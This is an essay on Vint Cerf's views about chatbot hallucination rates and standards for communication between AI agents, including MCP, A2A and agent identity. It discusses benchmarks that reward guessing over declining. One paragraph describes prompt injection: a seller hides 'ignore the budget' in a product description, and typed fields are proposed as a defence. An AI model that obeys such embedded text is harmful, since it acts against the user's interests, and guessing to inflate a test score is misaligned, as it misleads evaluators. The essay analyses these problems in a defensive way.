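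If a test gives one point for a correct answer and no penalty for an error, a model with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average by guessing and none by declining, so a model that always guesses gets the higher score. If each error deducts a point, guessing earns an average of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, and declining is better. More generally, if the chance of being right is *p* and an error deducts *k* points, guessing is better only when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of one point and 75% for a penalty of three. Kalai and colleagues proposed that test questions should state the penalty, so that a model can adjust how readily it answers.

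They illustrated the problem with the results of two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, which the models answered without web search. The last two rows of the table show the models' scores under each of the two scoring rules.

| Per 100 questions | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24 | 22 |
| Wrong | 75 | 26 |
| Declined | 1 | 52 |
| Score if errors are free | 24 | 22 |
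| Score if each error costs a point | −51 | −4 |

The older model, o4-mini, scores two points higher under the usual rule, although it gives almost three times as many false answers. These rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because SimpleQA uses questions selected because an earlier model, GPT-4, tended to get them wrong. But the comparison shows that a developer can remove most of a model's false answers without teaching it any more facts.

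### Measured rates, with and without search

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) ran something close to Cerf's experiment on a larger scale in *FActScore*. They asked chatbots for biographies of people who have Wikipedia pages, split each biography into single facts and had human checkers compare these with Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported only 58% of the facts in ChatGPT's biographies, and the figure was lower for less well-known people. Perplexity, which searches the web before it answers, reached about 72%. Some of the unsupported facts may have been true but missing from Wikipedia. Even so, Cerf's bad obituary was evidently not an isolated case, and Perplexity still made many errors despite searching the web.

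OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives error rates for prompts representative of what ChatGPT's users ask, with search switched on. A second model with web access checked the responses and found at least one major factual error in 22% of those from o3, an earlier reasoning model, and in 4.8% of those from GPT-5 when it reasoned before answering. Since the checker was a language model, it will have missed some errors and reported others that were not there. OpenAI has released several newer models since August 2025, so 4.8% probably overstates the error rate of its best model today.

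These percentages are not directly comparable, because *FActScore* counts individual facts, the system card counts whole answers, and SimpleQA consists of questions chosen to be hard. Within each test, though, the difference between the models is large.

### Is the 2023 complaint out of date?

In *Revenge of the Bots*, his column of June 2025, Cerf recalled his complaints about hallucination and wrote that LLMs were now "increasingly useful and reliable". Google's Gemini helped to write the rest of the column. In a passage about factual accuracy, it credits retrieval, in which the system looks up documents and gives them to the model with the question, with improvements of "42%-68%". The column doesn't name the research behind this figure, so readers can't check it. Cerf had complained of the same flaw in 2023, when he asked for provenance. In the same issue, another columnist, Peter Denning,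 answered "Not likely" when he asked whether anyone can trust large language models, according to the bibliography at Netlib.

For someone as famous as Cerf, the complaint is probably out of date. The facts of his career appear on thousands of pages, and a chatbot with search can read several of them before answering. Even without search, a small model now gets the basics right. LLMpedia's *Vint Cerf*, an encyclopedia entry that GPT-5-mini wrote without looking anything up, begins with his correct date and place of birth, though these are among the easiest facts about him to learn.

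*New sources of inaccuracy*, an article in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, takes the opposite view. It acknowledges OpenAI's statement that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less, but argues that the problem will persist as long as models work by predicting the next token. That explanation is slightly off, because GPT-5-thinking-mini predicts tokens just as o4-mini does, yet makes about a third as many errors because it declines to answer more often. A trade-off will persist, since a model that declines whenever it is unsure also withholds some answers that would have been right.

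Errors about people who are not famous are better evidence that the complaint still holds. In July 2025 Nugent reported that Google's AI summaries, which appear above its search results, had given a real man named Fintan a fictional family. Some of the relatives were people with similar names, others came from articles that also mentioned Fintan, and a few had no source. Cerf had found the same error in his obituary two years earlier, but this time it came from a product of his own employer that could draw on the web. Search supplies documents, but the model still has to match each one to the right Fintan. The summary included links, much as Cerf had wanted, but a reader who trusts the summary has no reason to open them.

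A model that relies on its training data can also be out of date. In *I asked ChatGPT what day Dick Cheney died*, Abernathy describes a long argument in late 2025 in which ChatGPT denied that the former vice-president was dead. It corrected itself only after checking news sites. A search easily fixes this kind of error, if the system runs one.

The main point of Cerf's January 2025 essay was about users, and falling error rates do not answer it. He predicted that chatbots' ease of use and "superficial appearance of rationality" would almost certainly lead to unwarranted trust, because people value convenience over risk. He listed the available remedies, including human feedback during training and links to specialised models, and judged them imperfect. He also wanted AI assistants to keep audit trails so people could find out afterwards what had gone wrong.

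If users trust a more accurate chatbot more and check it less, they may believe as many false answers as before. Suppose a chatbot gets 20 of 100 answers wrong, its users check 80% of its answers, and checking always exposes an error. They will believe four false answers. If a better model gets only five wrong, but its users trust it and check only 10%, they will believe four or five. The obituary test cannot detect this effect because Cerf would not have believed a false report of his own death.

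## AI agents and the case for common standards, 2024 to 2026

AI agents complete tasks for users by taking actions, such as calling other programs or other agents. A chatbot's false answer does harm only if somebody believes it, but an agent can spend money on a misunderstanding before anyone reads its output. In April 2026, on the JLS Podcast episode *Internet Creator Vint Cerf on AI, AGI & What Comes Next*, Cerf said he was terrified by agents whose actions have consequences in the real world. He imagined telling one "I need transportation" and finding that it had bought a Ferrari he couldn't afford.

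His columns on agents deal mostly with a narrower problem, how agents from different makers can understand each other and work together through agreed formats and rules. TCP/IP, which Cerf co-designed, is one of the most successful examples of this interoperability, so he had more to offer here than on neural networks, though he continued to call himself a non-expert.

### A text protocol for AI systems

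Cerf took up the subject after a chance meeting with Jake Taylor, the new lead of the AI Safety Institute Consortium at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In *Thoughts on AI Interoperability* (April 2024), he observed that some LLMs could already call other programs, for example by sending a calculation to the mathematics package MATLAB. He worried that ordinary language was too ambiguous for such requests. He suggested that AI systems might need a standard for exchanging information, with an agreed syntax (how a message is put together) and semantics (what it means).

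The Internet's core protocols are binary, but Cerf suggested that a protocol for AI agents could be mostly text, which people find easier to debug. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released seven months later and many agents now use to call tools, does send its messages as readable text.

The column also covers federated learning, which Cerf described as something that might work. Google, his employer, had published the method in 2016 and was trying it on phone keyboards a year later. Several organisations train copies of one network on their own data, and a server averages the weights in proportion to the amount of data behind each copy. If a hospital with 3,000 scans arrives at 0.2 for some weight and a hospital with 1,000 scans arrives at 0.6, the combined weight is (3,000 × 0.2 + 1,000 × 0.6) / 4,000 = 0.3. The copies normally start from the same weights, and the server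 repeats the averaging many times. Because the copies must have the same structure, the method can't make two companies' different models work together, so those models have to exchange messages.

### Knowbots and a safety test

In *Building Safer and Interoperable AI Systems* (2025), Cerf revisited "knowbots", or knowledge robots, which he and Robert Kahn had explored 35 years earlier for digital libraries. A knowbot was a piece of code that travelled around the Internet. Each "knowbot hotel" gave it access to content and computing power, and it could clone itself to do several parts of a task at once, then return with the results. The idea got as far as modest prototypes before the Web existed.

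Today's agents mostly stay on their operators' computers and send messages to other services, so a server doesn't have to run a stranger's program. But an LLM agent often has to interpret instructions written in ordinary language, whereas a knowbot arrived with code that the host would execute exactly.

Cerf thought that any such scheme should start with the question "What could possibly go wrong?" He suggested AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, as one way to find out. He compared it to fuzzing, in which testers feed a program many odd inputs to see what breaks it. Cerf rightly called grading "the hard part". Fuzzing is easier because a crash is obvious, whereas somebody has to judge whether a chatbot's answer is inappropriate.

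Version 1.0 of AILuminate, released in December 2024, covers 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm and bad specialist advice. It has about 24,000 prompts, and MLCommons keeps half of them secret so that developers can't train their models to pass. A group of LLMs classifies each answer as acceptable or unacceptable. Most grades depend on how often a system gives unacceptable answers compared with a reference, which MLCommons based on openly available models. The last column of the table is based on a hypothetical reference that gives 240 unacceptable answers to 12,000 prompts.

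| Grade | Rate of unacceptable answers | Number in 12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% | Under 12 |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference's | Under 120 |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference's | 120 to 360 |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference's | 360 to 720 |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference's | Over 720 |

A grade of "Good" means typical of the reference models, which may not be good enough for a given use. The LLM judges may also share blind spots with the models they grade. A bigger limitation for agents is that the test covers only single answers to single prompts. Cerf imagined using an overall safety metric when connecting one LLM to another, but two agents with excellent grades can still book the wrong flight if they interpret a date differently.

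### How a request loses its meaning

Cerf illustrated misunderstanding with someone who asks for a glass of water and gets a flyswatter. He wrote that this happens to him all the time, but that he wears hearing aids. A mishearing like this resembles a message altered in transit. Engineers have long used checksums, numbers computed from a message, to detect most such changes. Ambiguity is harder to deal with, because the receiver can get every word intact and still misunderstand the message.

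Suppose a woman in London tells her assistant on Wednesday 2 December 2026, "Get me to Boston by next Friday for under 500." Next Friday could be 4 or 11 December. Boston could be the city in Massachusetts or the town in Lincolnshire. She means pounds, but an American airline's agent may treat the figure as dollars, and she hasn't said whether it covers a return trip. Her assistant asks a travel company's agent for "a flight to Boston by Friday, budget 500", which drops the word "next". The travel company's agent then paraphrases that request for the airline's agent, which never receives the original.

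If each hand-over independently keeps the meaning 95% of the time, ten hand-overs in a row keep it about 60% of the time (0.95^10). Real errors probably cluster in the most ambiguous requests, which would make that figure higher. If all the errors fell on the same 5% of requests, the other 95% would keep their meaning through all ten hand-overs.

Cerf proposed a controlled vocabulary, meaning a set of terms with agreed meanings, and a way for agents to confirm intent. In a typed message, each piece of information has a named field and a fixed kind of value:

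- Destination: BOS (the airport code for Boston, Massachusetts)
- Arrive by: 2026-12-11, 18:00, Boston time
- Maximum price: 500 GBP, including the return flight

A program can reject this message if the currency is missing, but it can't detect a wrong date. If the traveller meant 4 December and the assistant enters another day, every later agent will copy the error. Most of the risk now lies in turning her sentence into fields, so the assistant should check with her at that step. It shows her the full date, the state, the currency and the return flight, and waits for her to confirm. Repeating her own words wouldn't help, because they could both agree on "next Friday" and mean different days.

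The figures below assume that a confirmation catches and corrects four misreadings out of five, and that agents copy typed fields without error.

| Method | Meaning survives ten hand-overs |
|---|---|
| Free text, no confirmation | 60% |
| Free text, confirmation at every hand-over | 90% |
| Typed fields from the first hand-over, no confirmation | 95% |
| Typed fields, and the user confirms them once | 99% |

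Agents are unlikely to copy instructions perfectly. An agent that divides a trip into flights and hotels has to reinterpret the budget, and "maximum price" works only if everyone agrees on whether it includes baggage.

Cerf does not mention that researchers have tried something like his vocabulary before. In the 1990s they designed agent languages, KQML and then FIPA's Agent Communication Language, that labelled each message as a request, a refusal, a statement of fact and so on. FIPA defined the labels by what the sender believed and intended. Outsiders can't inspect a program's beliefs, so they couldn't check whether an agent was using the labels properly. Neither language caught on widely. A new vocabulary would do better to define its terms by facts that outsiders can verify, such as whether an airline is holding a seat until noon.

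### Is natural language good enough?

Cerf maintained this position at the Open Frontier conference on 30 June 2026, a week before he left Google, when he told a panel on open-source infrastructure that agents would revive the demand for common technical standards. According to CircleID, he said natural language alone would not let machines coordinate and predicted that formal protocols would emerge. InternetUA's *«Батько інтернету» Вінтон Серф* (2026) reports an interview in which he repeated his warning about ambiguity between agents built on different models. He also asked for audit trails that would hold up in court, and for a rule that a person or company, never the software, is responsible for what an agent does.

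He returned to precise communication among agents in a later column, according to his author page at Communications of the ACM. His 2026 columns include "Does AI Now Represent a Paradigm Shift?" in February and "It's about Time" in April, according to the magazine's April issue. "Cerf's Up" is missing from the July issue, but recent columns appeared in even-numbered months, so this is weak evidence that the column has ended.

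There is a good case against Cerf on natural language. LLMs are useful because they accept requests that nobody planned for, whereas a form has only the fields its designers thought of. If the traveller adds that small planes make her ill, a booking form may have nowhere to put it. An agent can also ask which Friday she means. Models are improving too, and if each hand-over kept the meaning 99.5% of the time, ten in a row would keep it about 95% of the time without a standard.

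Groups of agents also fail for reasons other than misunderstanding. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues classified failures in the records of several such systems. A little over two-fifths came from how people had designed the system or specified the task, about a third from the agents' dealings with each other, and the rest from poor checking of the results. In some of the failures between agents, an agent did not ask for clarification, which Cerf's confirmation step would help with. In others, an agent ignored what another had told it, and a typed message would not help with that. The systems ran on models that are now old. The agents within each system were also designed to work together, so the study may understate the trouble between agents from different companies.

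Security may be a better reason than ambiguity to use typed fields, though Cerf does not make that argument in either interoperability column. An LLM receives instructions and data as the same kind of text, so a dishonest seller can hide "ignore the budget" in a product description and hope the buyer's agent follows it. A field that accepts only a date or an amount cannot contain such an instruction. Agents should probably use typed fields for whatever commits the user (money, dates, permissions) and text for the rest.

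### What MCP and A2A settle

The current protocols allow this mixture but don't require it. Most solve different problems at different layers, as Green (2026) explains in *AI Agent Standards*. MCP connects an agent to tools. A tool's provider describes it in ordinary text and supplies a schema, an exact list of the inputs and their types. The model reads the description, decides whether to use the tool, and fills in the inputs.

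Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025, connects agents to one another. An agent's operator publishes a card that lists its skills, and other agents send it tasks. Each task has a status, such as "working", "completed" or "input required". The last of these lets an agent stop and ask a question, which is part of what Cerf wanted.

Neither protocol defines what a request means. A valid A2A message may contain either structured data or the sentence about Boston. Shared vocabularies are more likely to develop one industry at a time. Digital Watch's *U.S. AI Standards Shaping the Future of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* reports on a panel where representatives of OpenAI and xAI described commerce protocols that let agents interact with payment systems and websites. Shopping is a natural place to start because prices and delivery dates have exact values.

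### Seven lessons from the Internet

In September 2025 Cerf and Mallik Tatipamula, chief technology officer of Ericsson Silicon Valley, published *What Lessons Can We Learn from the Internet for AI/ML Evolution?* on the magazine's blog. Their seven lessons are simplicity, layers, a simple core with the intelligence at the edges, open standards, resilience, incremental growth and neutral governance.

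The internet's lesson about simplicity applies well to AI agents. TCP/IP beat the more elaborate OSI model because it was lightweight and people could deploy it, and MCP probably spread for similar reasons. But standards committees designed OSI, so its defeat is also a reason not to design a complete agent vocabulary before many people have used one.

The lesson on open standards also applies to AI. The post criticizes the lack of an AI counterpart to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the Internet's standards in the open. This criticism was already slightly out of date, because A2A had moved to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects.

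The internet's layered design may be harder to apply to AI agents. A laptop can switch from a cable to Wi-Fi without any change to its email program because the layers in between have exact specifications. Two LLMs also share an interface, since both take in text and return text, but no specification defines what text they should return. An agent whose prompts worked with one model may break with another, and its operator can find out only by testing.

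For the same reason, an operator can add a tool through MCP without changing the other tools, but has to test everything again after changing the model. Some of the Internet's own upgrades were also difficult. Cerf and Tatipamula cite IPv6, the newer system of Internet addresses, yet only around half of Google's users connect through it some three decades after engineers first specified it. They also cite NAT, which lets many devices share one address but makes those devices harder to reach directly. That goes against Cerf and Tatipamula's own lesson about the edges.

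The analogy fails most clearly on resilience. When a packet goes missing or arrives damaged, TCP sends the same bits again. If a link loses 5% of packets at random, one retry reduces the failures to 0.25%. Cerf and Tatipamula wanted an equivalent safeguard against hallucinations and brittle reasoning, with backup agents. But a checksum can't reveal that a sentence is false, and the same model may repeat its mistake on a second attempt. If it did so 80% of the time, one retry would only reduce a 5% error rate to 4%, even with perfect error detection. Retrying works much better where a checker exists, as with formal proofs.

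Cerf and Tatipamula took the end-to-end principle as advice against putting everything into one central model, but the original argument for the principle is more useful here. However reliable each link in a network is, only the computers at the two ends can verify that a file has arrived intact. Similarly, only the traveller knows whether a ticket is the one she wanted, so checking with her before payment is better than several confirmations between agents.

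### Who writes the standards

The last and most political lesson is neutral governance, which Cerf and Tatipamula credited with the Internet's worldwide adoption. They proposed neutral registries for agent and model identifiers. But TCP/IP began with a powerful sponsor. The US Defense Department paid for it and moved its own network to it in 1983, 15 years before the founding of ICANN, which coordinates domain names. Agent protocols have also begun with powerful sponsors. Anthropic backed MCP, and Google, where Cerf then worked, backed A2A.

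One objection to early standards is that they entrench the firms that write them. A sponsor's engineers know the format first, and its products influence what the format can express. Waiting also has risks. In *Learning from Past Successes and Failures to Guide AI Interoperability*, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) warned that initiatives competing for dominance may themselves lock people in.

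Cerf has seen interoperability break lock-in. He got permission to connect MCI Mail, a commercial email service, to the Internet as an experiment, and the link opened in 1989. Rival services demanded the same connection, then found that their customers could all write to one another. On the JLS Podcast, he said they had lost their "protective moat". A thin protocol that anyone can implement may well break lock-in again. A shopping vocabulary is riskier, because a firm that writes it could make its own offers easier to describe than its rivals'.

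The sponsors have at least given up sole control. Cisco and its partners handed AGNTCY, a framework for finding, identifying and monitoring agents, to the Linux Foundation soon after Google donated A2A, according to The Letter Two's *Linux Foundation Takes Charge of AGNTCY* (2025). The Agentic AI Foundation now oversees MCP, and Consumer Reports has joined it to give public-interest technologists a say.

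Neutral control of a protocol does not make the models neutral, though. At a session that Digital Watch summarised in *WS #187 Bridging Internet AI Governance From Theory to Practice*, Renata Mielli of Brazil's internet steering committee said that interoperability could transfer to AI but that net neutrality might not. Unlike a router, which can treat all packets alike, a model that recommends a hotel has to prefer some hotels to others.

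Official work on standards is under way in many places. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, names six other organisations, as well as industry groups, and finds less duplication than one might expect between the IETF and the W3C, which sets standards for the Web. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, NIST's successor to the AI Safety Institute, leads an Agent Standards Initiative to develop voluntary standards for security, identity and authorisation.

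Cerf next turned to agent identity. In July 2026 he joined the advisory council of Innovation Labs, which wants to give each agent a lasting identity tied to a domain name and backed by cryptographic proof, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity*. Innovation Labs has submitted the design, DNSid, to the IETF. In schemes of this kind, the owner of a domain publishes a key, the agent signs its messages, and the receiver uses the key to check the signature. The parent company, Identity Digital, runs domain-name registries and so has a commercial interest in the idea. Domain Name Wire (2026) notes that GoDaddy and other domain companies are also promoting the domain name system for this purpose.

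Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026), in *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency*, compare AI agents to brokers and estate agents, who act for others on incomplete information and may inadvertently act against their clients' interests. Anyone who deals with a broker wants to know whom the broker represents and what the client has authorised. DNSid addresses the first question, but it traces an agent only as far as the domain's owner. If that owner is a shell company, an injured customer may still have nobody to sue. Establishing authorisation requires a separate record of what the user agreed to, such as the date, price and destination that the traveller confirmed.
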